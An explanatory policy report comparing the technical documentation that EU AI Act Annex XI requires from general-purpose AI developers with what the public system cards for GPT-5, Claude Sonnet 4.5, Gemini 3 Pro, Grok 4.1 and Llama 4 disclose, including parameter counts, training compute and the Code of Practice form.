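# What EU AI Act Annex XI requires that public system cards leave out

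## Annex XI, system cards and how the two are compared

Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the technical information that a company must record about each general-purpose AI model it puts on the European market. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Act calls such a company a "provider", and this report uses "developer" to mean the same thing. The required information ranges from simple facts, such as the release date, to the computation and energy used in training. It is intended for regulators, mainly the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

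When a large developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's capabilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. System cards and Annex XI only partly overlap. The items that Annex XI lists but no public document includes are a rough guide to what developers may be willing to tell a regulator in confidence but not publish.

### Who gets to read the documentation

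Article 53(1)(a) requires a developer to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and include at least the contents of Annex XI, "for the purpose of providing it, upon request" to the AI Office and national authorities. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The developer must write this documentation for every model the duty covers, even if nobody asks for it, but does not have to hand it over under this provision until a request arrives.

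The Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code of July 2025 that developers can follow to show compliance, is more exact about timing. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) is an unofficial reproduction of its full text. Signatories commit to having the documentation ready when the model goes on the market and to keeping earlier versions until ten years after that date. A developer could keep complete documentation for all ten years without anyone outside the company reading it.

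Article 53 also requires model developers to give a shorter list of facts (Annex XII) to downstream developers, the companies that build AI systems on their models, without waiting to be asked. Model developers must have a copyright policy as well. Only Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish anything, namely a summary of the content they used for training. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) attributes these different levels of disclosure to the EU principles of transparency and proportionality, under which more sensitive information goes to a smaller audience with a stricter duty of confidence.

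The wording on trade secrets fits that reading. Article 53 includes a reservation for intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets in the duty towards downstream developers, but not in the duty towards the AI Office. Instead, Article 53(7) puts whatever the authorities obtain, "including trade secrets", under the confidentiality obligations of Article 78. So a developer that regards its parameter count as a trade secret can decline to publish it and may have an argument for keeping it from a customer, but on the face of Article 53 it has no ground for leaving it out of the regulators' file.

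According to the Code, Article 78 requires recipients to respect the confidentiality of the information they receive and protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) addresses the risk that secrets could leak through a formal proceeding. A company that faces a fine may see the European Commission's file, which could contain another company's documents. The company facing the fine receives the documents behind the preliminary findings with business secrets redacted. Unredacted copies go to named lawyers, economists and technical experts who are not its employees, though in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

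Developers that signed the Code's safety and security chapter send the AI Office a Model Report, without being asked, by the time a systemic-risk model (one with the most advanced capabilities) reaches the market. The report describes the model's risks and the measures against them, and developers may redact only what national security law requires. The public gets a summarised version, without sensitive commercial information, only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), as archived by AGORA, only encourages signatories to consider whether they can publicly disclose some or all of the documentation on the Section 1 items of Annex XI.

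### Requests, fines and dates

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request the Annex XI documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, so Annex XI is a minimum. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the request is sent. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for a bad answer. A panel of independent scientific experts can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its own tasks. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office.

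The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. A developer risks a fine if it intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request, or if it supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Article 53 creates no similar risk for a developer whose system card lacks detail, because the article does not require anyone to publish one. This difference is a reason to expect regulators to receive more information than the public, even from a developer that is not especially secretive.

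According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that in the year between, the AI Office could engage with developers informally but could not compel them. The change in August 2026 was less abrupt than the dates suggest. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not sufficient. The AI Office had already been receiving information through those dialogues, so a lack of formal requests would not show that it had no information.

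*Article 111*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, so it does not yet have to hold an Annex XI file for that model.

There is also a narrow exemption for open-source models. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish information on its architecture and usage as well as the weights. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models.

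### What is on the list

Annex XI has two sections. Section 1 applies to every general-purpose model that the duty covers. Section 2 adds items for systemic-risk models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class when its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps that serve as the usual measure of computation. The Commission can also designate a model below that line. In paraphrase, the items are these:

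| Point | What the developer documents |
|---|---|
| Section 1, 1(a) | The tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of AI system it can go into |
| Section 1, 1(b) | The acceptable use policy |
| Section 1, 1(c) | The release date and the methods of distribution |
| Section 1, 1(d) | The architecture and the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) |
| Section 1, 1(e) | The modality and format of inputs and outputs, such as text or images |
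| Section 1, 1(f) | The licence |
| Section 1, 2(a) | The technical means of building the model into a system, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools |
| Section 1, 2(b) | The design of the model and of its training, with the methods, the key choices and the reasons for them, and what the model optimises for |
| Section 1, 2(c) | The training, testing and validation data: type, origin, quantity and main characteristics; how the developer obtained, selected and processed them; checks for unsuitable sources and for bias |
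| Section 1, 2(d) | The computation used for training, and the training time |
| Section 1, 2(e) | The energy consumption, known or estimated |
| Section 2, 1 | The evaluation strategies and their results |
| Section 2, 2 | Adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and adaptations of the model such as fine-tuning |
| Section 2, 3 | The system architecture: how software components feed into each other |

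Point 1 of Section 1 covers a general description of the model, much of which a customer would need anyway. Point 2 covers how the developer made the model. The Commission can amend the list as technology develops, and it can set methods for measuring the quantities in 2(d) and 2(e) so that different developers' figures are comparable.

The Code splits the annex between two of its chapters. The transparency chapter covers Section 1 through the *Model Documentation Form*, a template that turns the items into fields and marks who may receive each one. Measure 10.1 of the safety and security chapter covers Section 2, but less closely. It includes evaluation strategies and results, and the integration of software components, in nearly the annex's terms, but it has no separate entry for adversarial testing and instead has one for safety mitigations. Signatories can hardly leave out adversarial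 testing, though, because the Commission's FAQ lists conducting and documenting it among the duties for systemic-risk models. Measure 10.1 also calls for a detailed description of the model's architecture, whereas the Form recommends describing it in 20 words.

The presumption of systemic risk depends on training compute, which Annex XI covers but developers need not publish. If a developer keeps the figure confidential, the public cannot use it to check whether the presumption applies. Developers must still notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

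### What a system card is

System cards grew out of the "model card", which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short, standard description of a trained model. Developers have since extended the idea in various ways. OpenAI and Anthropic call their release documents system cards, while Google, xAI and Meta call theirs model cards. "System card" covers both here, because the titles don't reliably show what the documents contain.

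System cards have no common template. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, so the format cannot have begun as a response to Annex XI. Developers write the cards for customers, researchers, journalists and policymakers, and choose the topics themselves. A card may spend many pages on a subject that the annex does not mention and omit one that the annex lists.

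Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed documentation for Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 and found that its emphasis varied by company. OpenAI's had the most extensive safety evaluations, including red-teaming by several outside organisations. Anthropic's had the most granular reporting, including studies of the model's internal workings and assessments of its welfare. xAI's concentrated on refusals, robustness against attack and dual-use risk. They credited only Google's and Meta's with sections on sustainability or environmental footprint. These one-line descriptions don't show whether the sustainability sections contain an energy figure, which is what point 2(e) covers.

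Their study also shows why a comparison by headings would fail. Across the five models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, they counted 947 different section names. Information on usage alone appeared under 97 labels. They attribute part of the inconsistency to competition, since detailed disclosure can expose a developer's training methods, data sources or architecture. They do not test this explanation, but it fits the annex rather well, because those subjects correspond to points 2(b), 2(c) and 1(d) of Section 1.

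### The 2025 sample and the rating

The comparison starts with the system cards for five models, each from a different large developer. Four of the models came out after the duties began. The list of signatories comes from the European Commission's page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| Developer and model | Release | Title of the document | Code of Practice | Annex XI file due |
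|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | August 2025 | System card | Signed | At release |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | System card | Signed | At release |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Model card | Signed | At release |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | Model card | Safety and security chapter only | At release |
| Meta, Llama 4 | April 2025 | Model card | Not on the list | By 2 August 2027 |

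The Act applies whether or not a developer signs, but signing changes how the developer shows compliance. xAI has to show by other adequate means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties, and Meta would have to do the same once the duties apply to it. All five developers have released newer models since the 2025 sample, and their 2026 cards help check whether a gap in that sample was a one-time omission or a regular practice.

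Outsiders cannot read the Annex XI files, so the comparison is between what the law requires developers to record and what they have published. It cannot show what any developer wrote for the AI Office. It applies the Section 2 items to all five models, whatever their legal class, to keep them comparable.

Each item gets one of three ratings, based on the published information that corresponds to it. "Full" means that a reader can learn everything the item covers. "Partial" means that some of it is missing or that the developer offers only generalities. For example, point 1(d) is partial if a developer names a model's architecture but withholds the number of parameters. "None" means that the search found no corresponding information. This rating is less certain than the other two, because one overlooked web page could overturn it. Items that combine many facts are hard to satisfy in full.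 For example, a developer could publish a good deal about its data and still be rated partial on point 2(c).

The scale resembles the one Mamirov and colleagues used, which has the levels "detailed", "mentioned" and "absent". But their baseline combined Annex IV, the Act's documentation list for high-risk AI systems, with a transparency index from Stanford University, so a high score in their study does not imply a high score on Annex XI.

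Each rating also records whether the information is in the card or in another public document, because developers would not normally put several of the items in a card. Use policies and licence terms usually have their own web pages, and the Form accepts a link for both, so their absence from a system card does not suggest secrecy. A missing parameter count is harder to explain this way if no other page gives it.

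## How precisely regulators may ask

Annex XI lists quantities such as the number of parameters without setting a level of precision, so "over a trillion" and "1.2 trillion" could both be acceptable answers. For companies that sign the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, the code's *Model Documentation Form* sets the level of precision. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced the form. Each field has three boxes, for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream developers, and a cross marks each recipient that may have the answer.

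Most fields have a single version, which a recipient either gets or doesn't. But four quantities have several versions that differ in precision, and the AI Office always gets the most precise one.

| Quantity | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | The same range |
| Size of the training, testing and validation data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
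| Computation used for training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed and hardware days, each to at least one significant figure | One of four ranges | Nothing |

The coarser versions leave out a lot of detail. If a national authority reads that training took 10^25 operations, the model could be just over the threshold for systemic risk or nearly ten times past it. The parameter ranges start at "1 to 500 million" and end at "over 1 trillion", so a model of 1.2 trillion parameters and one of 5 trillion fall in the same range. The ranges for training time are under one month, one to three months, three to six, and more than six. Hardware days are the number of chips multiplied by the days they ran, and developers list them by type of chip, so the AI Office also learns what hardware the developer used.

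### What the ranges suggest about sensitivity

An empty box is weak evidence that the drafters thought a fact was sensitive. The fields for required hardware and software go only to downstream developers, but there seems little reason to hide a list of compatible chips from the AI Office. The technical means of building the model into a system also go only to downstream developers, even though Annex XI includes them in the regulators' file (Section 1, point 2(a)). National authorities don't get the maximum input size, which developers routinely advertise. In these cases, the drafters more likely thought the recipient had no use for the information. Lack of need also explains why downstream developers get nothing on compute, since Annex XII doesn't include it.

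The ranges are better evidence. Writing "1.2 trillion" takes no more work than ticking "over 1 trillion", so the range only spares the developer from disclosing the exact number. The clearest case is the number of parameters, which Annex XII lists for downstream developers without qualification and the Form turns into a range. The drafters may have relied on Article 53's reservation for trade secrets, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, by the working group's chair and vice-chair, Oliver and Bommasani, gives no reason for the ranges. A downstream developer can request the exact number as additional information, which signatories normally provide within 14 days, but only if it needs the number to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. The model's developer can still invoke trade secrets.

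National authorities get rounded figures too, although Article 78 binds both them and the AI Office to confidentiality. The drafters may have worried about leaks, since many more people see a figure that goes to authorities across the EU. They may also have thought that an authority checking a high-risk system built on someone else's model rarely needs a second significant figure.

Energy doesn't follow the pattern. National authorities and the AI Office both receive a figure for training energy in megawatt-hours and a benchmark of the computation needed to run the model, each to two significant figures. Either the drafters thought energy was less sensitive than compute, or they didn't consider how easily compute can be estimated from energy.

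All three recipients get a description of how the developer cleaned and processed its data, even though this might seem like valuable know-how. Only regulators get the description of how the developer obtained and selected the data, including the rights to third-party data. That description would reveal a developer's exposure to copyright claims, which may be why the drafters limited it to regulators, but this is only a guess.

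### Short answers and detailed descriptions

The text fields are much less demanding than the numerical ones. These are the recommended lengths for the fields on how the developer made the model:

| Field | Recommended length |
|---|---|
| Model architecture | 20 words |
| Design specifications of the model | 100 words |
| Training process | 400 words |
| Reasons for the key design choices in training | 200 words |
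| How the developer obtained and selected data | 300 words |
| Scope and main characteristics of the data | 200 words |
| Data curation | 300 words |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources | 400 words |
| Measures to detect bias | 200 words |

With the fields on use and integration, and one on how the developer measured energy, the recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words. Developers can write more, but the examples on the Form don't encourage it. The example for architecture is "a transformer architecture", the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The sample answer for the training process would also fit a great many language models. It describes a model that starts from random weights, learns to predict the next word in one pass over a large body of text, and then goes through ten passes over data on human preferences.

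So a regulator with a completed Form might know little more about a model's architecture than someone who has read a reasonably open system card. The regulator's main advantage would be in the numbers. But the AI Office can ask for more than the Form covers, and a thin answer could lead to a second request.

Developers of systemic-risk models face a more demanding request. Measure 10.1 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) asks signatories for a "detailed description", available to the AI Office on request, of the model's architecture, its evaluations, its safety mitigations and, as far as the developer knows, how it fits into larger systems.

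Signatories also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. If they rely on a particular practice to show that they follow the chapter, they keep track of why they chose it. They don't have to store this material in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks.

The chapter's glossary doesn't define "detailed", but one of the chapter's recitals makes the level of detail in documentation proportionate to the systemic risk, so the AI Office could reasonably expect more about a more dangerous model. Twenty words would hardly count as detailed for any model. For a developer that has signed both chapters, the Form's architecture field is therefore more like a label for a longer document that the AI Office can request separately. Measure 10.1 doesn't give national authorities or downstream developers access to that document.

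xAI is in an odd position here. It signed only the safety chapter, so it has committed itself to a detailed description of its systemic-risk models' architecture but not to the Form's 20 words, or to two significant figures for anything.

### A worked example

An invented model shows how much difference the second significant figure makes. It has 1.2 × 10^12 parameters (1.2 trillion), and its developer trained it in a single pass over 3.6 × 10^13 tokens (36 trillion), the word fragments that a language model processes. The model is dense, which means that every parameter takes part in processing every token. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) has an approximation for large models of this kind:

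training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training procedure works backwards to correct the parameters. For the invented model this gives:

6 × (1.2 × 10^12) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 operations

That is 26 times the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

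The same annex has a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, the share of that speed they achieved. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the European Commission (2025) assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, the invented model would need about 6.1 million chip-days, for example 60,000 chips for 101 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling (another invented figure), training would use about 200,000 megawatt-hours.

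Suppose also that the developer's system card gives none of these figures. The public would still have the training-content summary, in which the size of the data appears as a broad band. Mistral AI (2026), in the summary for its Ministral 3 8B model, had three bands to choose from for text, and ticked the highest, more than 10 trillion tokens. The recipients would then see this:

| | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers, from the Form | Public |
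|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.2 × 10^12 | Over 1 trillion | Over 1 trillion | Nothing |
| Training tokens | 3.6 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^13 | Nothing | More than 10 trillion |
| Training compute | 2.6 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training time | 1 × 10^2 days; 6 × 10^6 H100 days | 3 to 6 months | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training energy | 2.0 × 10^5 MWh | 2.0 × 10^5 MWh | Nothing | Nothing |

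The AI Office can check the first three figures against one another, because any two of them give the third. For example, dividing 2.6 × 10^26 by six times the number of tokens gives 1.2 trillion parameters. The AI Office can also check the reported compute against the hardware days. Six million H100 days at full speed would be about 5.1 × 10^26 operations, so the reported compute implies that the chips ran at roughly half their peak, as the Commission assumes in its own examples. A much higher implied utilisation would suggest either an error or the use of lower-precision arithmetic, which runs faster on these chips.

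These checks are rough. The Commission accepts compute estimates accurate to within 30%, so a reported 2.6 × 10^26 could mean anything from 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^26. A developer could misstate its figure by a fifth without these checks revealing it. But if it reported 9 × 10^25 with the same parameter and token counts, about a third of the compute calculated from them, the AI Office would have an obvious reason to question the figure.

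National authorities can make a similar estimate with wider margins. If 10^26 stands for anything between 1 and 10 × 10^26, and 4 × 10^13 for anything between 3.5 and 4.5 × 10^13, the model has at most about 4.8 trillion parameters, whereas the range on the Form has no upper limit. The energy figure could narrow the estimate much further. An authority that knew or guessed the chip type, power draw and utilisation could work back from 2.0 × 10^5 megawatt-hours to about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, close to the number that the Form reserves for the AI Office.

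A reader of the card can do none of this. With only a lower limit on the number of tokens, the reader can't work out the parameters or the compute, or detect a contradiction in the developer's private figures. Developers also have a reason to withhold these facts together. At least for a dense model, anyone who knows two of the three figures can estimate the third, so a developer that wants to keep one secret must withhold at least two.

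For real models, the formula can give the wrong figure even when the provider has reported accurately. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The Form has a field for the total number of parameters but none for the number active on each token. If the invented model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, training would take about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, but an official who applied the formula to the total would expect ten times as much.

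Repeated passes over the same data cause a different mismatch. In one European Commission example, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. The Form records the size of the data, so the AI Office would also need the number of passes to calculate that total. It might find that number in the description of the training process.

Synthetic data, which another model generates for use in training, complicates the compute figure. For a systemic-risk model, the Commission counts the computation spent on generating any synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples the developer discarded. Suppose that a tenth of the invented model's tokens are synthetic, that a model of the same size generated them, and that the developer kept only the best tenth of the output. Generating all of it would add about 8.6 × 10^25 operations,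 because producing a token takes roughly a third as much computation as training on it. The developer would correctly report 3.5 × 10^26, a third more than the formula's result. But the Commission doesn't require developers to count evaluations, failed experiments or the training of a separate reward model, which scores the main model's answers during training. Developers also document their assumptions and method in a field of the Form that both the AI Office and national authorities receive. A regulator that finds a mismatch can look there for the explanation or ask the developer for it.

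### How far the Form counts as evidence

The Form's layout is optional, but signatories of the transparency chapter commit under Measure 1.1 to documenting at least all the information in the Form. Developers that haven't signed the chapter still owe the AI Office the Annex XI items, but they haven't agreed to any of the precision levels and could argue that a rounder number satisfies the annex.

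The AI Office doesn't automatically see the answers either. According to the introduction to the Form, a request covers only items "strictly necessary" for the Office's tasks at the time, or for the supervisory tasks of a national authority. Measure 1.2 says only "necessary". A developer resisting a broad request would presumably quote the stricter wording. Oliver and Bommasani note that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could reply that the Act, not the Form, defines what it may request. Even on the narrow reading, an inquiry into whether a model exceeds the compute threshold would justify asking for parameters, tokens and compute together, though an inquiry into a copyright policy might justify none of them.

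Developers don't necessarily fill in every field on the Form. They may enter "N/A" for training energy if they can't estimate it because a compute or hardware provider hasn't given them critical information, but they should then state what kind of information they lack. Under Measure 1.3, signatories commit to controlling the quality of their documentation and protecting it from unintended changes. They do this internally, so an outsider can't tell a carefully completed Form from one with "N/A" where the answer would be awkward.

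The only information Measure 1.2 requires signatories to publish is contact details that the AI Office and downstream developers can use to request the documentation. Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* page provides contact details for inquiries about "information contained in the Model Documentation Form", which suggests that Google uses the template. People can request model documentation from OpenAI through its *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* page. OpenAI's help page, *EU AI Act*, distinguishes this documentation from the training-content summaries, which the company publishes. None of these pages contains a completed Form.

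The measure's encouragement to consider publishing more has little force, since a signatory could consider it, decide against it and still keep its commitment. Some developers outside the sample publish much of this material anyway. EPFL's *Apertus* page describes an open language model whose developers released the weights, along with documentation and source code for the training process and datasets. This shows that developers can publish such details, though a research team that wants others to reproduce its model has less to lose by doing so than a company whose competitors want to copy its model.

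## Model description, architecture and training method

A company that wants to build on one of the five models in the 2025 sample can look up nearly everything it needs to use the model, including what inputs it accepts, where to get it and what the terms forbid. Much less is public about how the model is built and trained. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) asks for both kinds of information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". That qualification might justify giving less detail about a small model, but hardly about these five.

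In the table below, "card" means most of the answer is in the system card or a document it links to. "Elsewhere" means most of it is in terms of service, developer documentation or other public pages.

| Item | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.1 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1(a) Tasks and types of system | Partial (card) | Partial (card) | Full (card) | Partial (card) | Full (card) |
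| 1(b) Acceptable use policy | Full (elsewhere) | Full (card) | Full (card) | Full (elsewhere) | Full (card) |
| 1(c) Release date and distribution | Full (card) | Full (elsewhere) | Full (card) | Full (elsewhere) | Full (card) |
| 1(d) Architecture and parameters | None | None | Partial (card) | None | Full (card) |
| 1(e) Inputs and outputs | Full (elsewhere) | Full (elsewhere) | Full (card) | Partial (card) | Full (card) |
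| 1(f) Licence | Full (elsewhere) | Full (elsewhere) | Full (card) | Full (elsewhere) | Full (card) |
| 2(a) Means of integration | Full (elsewhere) | Full (elsewhere) | Full (card) | Full (elsewhere) | Full (card) |
| 2(b) Design and training | Partial (card) | Partial (card) | Partial (card) | Partial (card) | Partial (elsewhere) |

### Tasks, terms and other facts for customers

Among closed developers, which don't release their models' weights, Google covers these items best. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists text, images, audio and video as inputs and text as the only output, with limits of about a million tokens in and 64,000 out. It names six distribution channels, including the Gemini app and the Gemini API, and links to the terms of use and integration instructions. Google also describes suitable applications, such as advanced coding, and the kinds of system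 the model should not be built into.

Some of the card's wording resembles the Code's Form. Google uses the Act's term "downstream providers" and says that using the model requires no particular hardware or software, which would fill in two of the Form's fields. The card mentions neither the Form nor the Act, but Google may well have had the Form in mind. If so, it probably left out the parameter count on purpose, because the card omits even the range that the Form gives downstream developers.

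Developer documentation is more precise. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* page gives limits of 1,048,576 input tokens and 65,536 output tokens, and adds PDF files to the inputs. It also lists the preview model as shut down. Pages like this are written for customers, so they can disappear with the product, whereas signatories of the Code keep their documentation for ten years.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 links to the company's usage policy, which covers prohibited uses and extra requirements for high-risk uses. The card's title page gives only the month of release, but Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* page gives the exact date, 29 September. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains which versions customers can reach through ChatGPT and which through the API, but the company's use policy and terms are on its website. Both developers describe what their models are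 good at, such as coding, but don't list the types of system the models suit, so both only partly meet point 1(a).

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) has the least for customers. It contains no use policy, no licence and no list of inputs and outputs. A reader can infer that the model accepts images only because xAI reports its score on a test of interpreting scientific figures. Even the release date is debatable. In its launch post, xAI describes a "silent rollout" from 1 to 14 November 2025, in which a growing share of users received preliminary versions. The card is dated 17 November, and VentureBeat reported that access through the API began on 19 November. Any of these could count as the release, depending on whether users have to know which model they are using.

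Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E* page has the Llama 4 model card, with the release date, intended and excluded uses, sample code and the full licence. The licence requires a company to get separate permission from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out. This is a reason to doubt that Llama 4 qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption, which requires a licence that lets anyone use the model.

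### Architecture and the number of parameters

The developers describe their models in these words:

| Model | Description in the card | Number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | "a unified system with a smart and fast model", together with a reasoning model and a router | None; some versions have the labels "mini" and "nano" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "a new hybrid reasoning large language model" | None |
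| Gemini 3 Pro | "sparse mixture-of-experts" and "transformer-based" | None |
| Grok 4.1 | "a new model featuring more natural, fluid dialogue" | None |
| Llama 4 | "auto-regressive language models that use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) architecture" | Scout 109 billion, Maverick 400 billion; 17 billion active in each |

OpenAI describes how several models work together, which belongs with the software components around a model (Section 2, point 3). The card lists a mini version of the main model, a mini version of the reasoning model and an "even smaller" nano version, but gives no size figures for any of them. OpenAI also matches each model to a predecessor, such as the main model to GPT-4o, but it hasn't published GPT-4o's size either.

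"None" is a slightly harsh rating for GPT-5's architecture, because "GPT" stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". The Form's own sample answer is "a transformer architecture", so the product's name is almost a sufficient answer. But OpenAI has used the name since 2018, so it is weak evidence about a model from 2025, and the card's section on data and training doesn't confirm that GPT-5 is a transformer.

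Anthropic's phrase "hybrid reasoning" means that users can switch between quick answers and an "extended thinking" mode, in which the model works for longer before it answers. Models with very different internal designs could offer that choice. "Sonnet" is a product family name, and the only hint of size in Anthropic's description is the word "large" in "large language model". xAI says that Grok 4.1 has Thinking and Non-Thinking configurations, but not whether they use the same network.

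Google is the only closed developer in the sample that names an architecture. It also says that the model learns which of its parts, the "experts", to use for each token, and that this design lets a developer enlarge the whole model without proportionally raising the cost of processing each token. This is more detail than the Form's sample answer gives, so an official might learn something new from only one of the Form's fields on architecture and size, the parameter count.

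Google also attributes part of Gemini 3 Pro's improvement over earlier models to "developments to the model architecture" but doesn't name them. These developments may have much more commercial value than the general type of architecture, which is probably worth little by now because competitors use it too.

Meta introduces Scout as a model with 17 billion parameters and 16 experts. The 17 billion are the parameters used for any one token, and the model has 109 billion in total. The total is less than 16 times 17 billion because the 17 billion include parameters that every token passes through. According to Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Maverick alternates ordinary layers with mixture-of-experts layers. Each mixture-of-experts layer has one expert that processes every token and 128 others, and each token goes to one of the 128. About 4% of Maverick's 400 billion parameters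 are active at a time.

The public knows more about Llama 4's size than the AI Office would learn from a completed Form, because Meta publishes the total parameter count to three significant figures rather than two, and also publishes the number of active parameters.

Developers cannot hide the parameter count of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters. To download Llama 4, people must first accept Meta's licence and hand over a large amount of personal information, according to the OSAI Index, a catalogue of how open AI models are. Parameter counts are also public for newer and larger open-weight models. Mistral AI's Mistral Large 4, from October 2026, reportedly has about 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. A national authority that saw only the Form's range for this model, "over 1 trillion", would have a less precise figure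 than the public.

Llama 4 Behemoth is a better test of whether a developer can tolerate publishing a model's parameter count, because nobody could download it. In April 2025, Meta announced that Behemoth was still in training, had served as a teacher for the smaller models, and had nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. Meta disclosed the size voluntarily, but it also wrote that it was "not yet" releasing Behemoth, which suggests that it expected the number to become public anyway.

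### The trade-secret argument

These examples show that a developer can publish its parameter count, but a closed developer might lose something by doing so. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information that isn't generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Meta gave up any trade secret claim of this kind for Scout and Maverick when it released the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI can still make such a claim.

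The parameter count is commercially valuable mostly because it can be used to estimate costs. The number of active parameters determines most of the computation for each token. At two operations per active parameter, Maverick needs about 34 billion operations per token, whereas a dense model of the same total size would need 800 billion. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and so how many chips. Scout's 109 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, take up about 55 gigabytes, so the model fits, as Meta promises, on a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Maverick, at one byte per parameter, takes up 400 gigabytes and needs a server with several such chips.

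Anyone can do this arithmetic for Llama 4. If OpenAI published the same two numbers for GPT-5, a competitor could estimate what OpenAI pays to run it and compare that with the published price to get some idea of how far OpenAI could cut it. The competitor would also learn how large a model OpenAI had found worth building for a given purpose, without paying for the experiments.

A model's size may not be such a valuable secret. Competitors can already guess it roughly from the model's speed and price, and knowing it would help them very little in building a comparable model, because the data and training method matter far more. The secret also loses value quickly because developers replace their models within months, so a developer that cared only about competition could publish a model's size after retiring it.

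Developers may also withhold a model's size because they don't want customers to judge the model by it, particularly if the new model is smaller than the last. In its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for withholding the architecture, model size and training method. The cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 give no reason, so the trade-secret explanation is an inference for Google and xAI.

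Trade secrecy is a reason not to publish a parameter count, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator. The EU AI Act makes no exception for trade secrets in the duty to provide information to the AI Office. The legal definition of a trade secret requires reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and a developer still meets that test if it gives the count to officials who are bound to confidentiality. Publishing the count in a system card permanently ends its status as a trade secret. A developer that refuses to publish the figure could therefore be quite willing to give it to regulators.

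### Training method

A developer can answer point 2(b) in increasing depth by naming the stages of training, describing how it carried them out, or explaining why it did so. All five developers name at least some stages, but the closed developers add little more, except about safety training.

The usual stages are pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection, and post-training or fine-tuning, which shapes its behaviour with examples and feedback. Anthropic names both stages and describes post-training in 42 words, saying that it included reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that receives a high score, and that the scores reflected feedback from humans and from AI.

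xAI needs 39 words for everything after pretraining and names more. It lists a middle stage, "mid-training", then supervised fine-tuning (training on sample answers) and reinforcement learning from three sources of reward: human feedback, "verifiable rewards", where software can check an answer, and other models acting as graders. So the card that has the least for customers is also the most specific of the four closed developers' cards on the stages of training.

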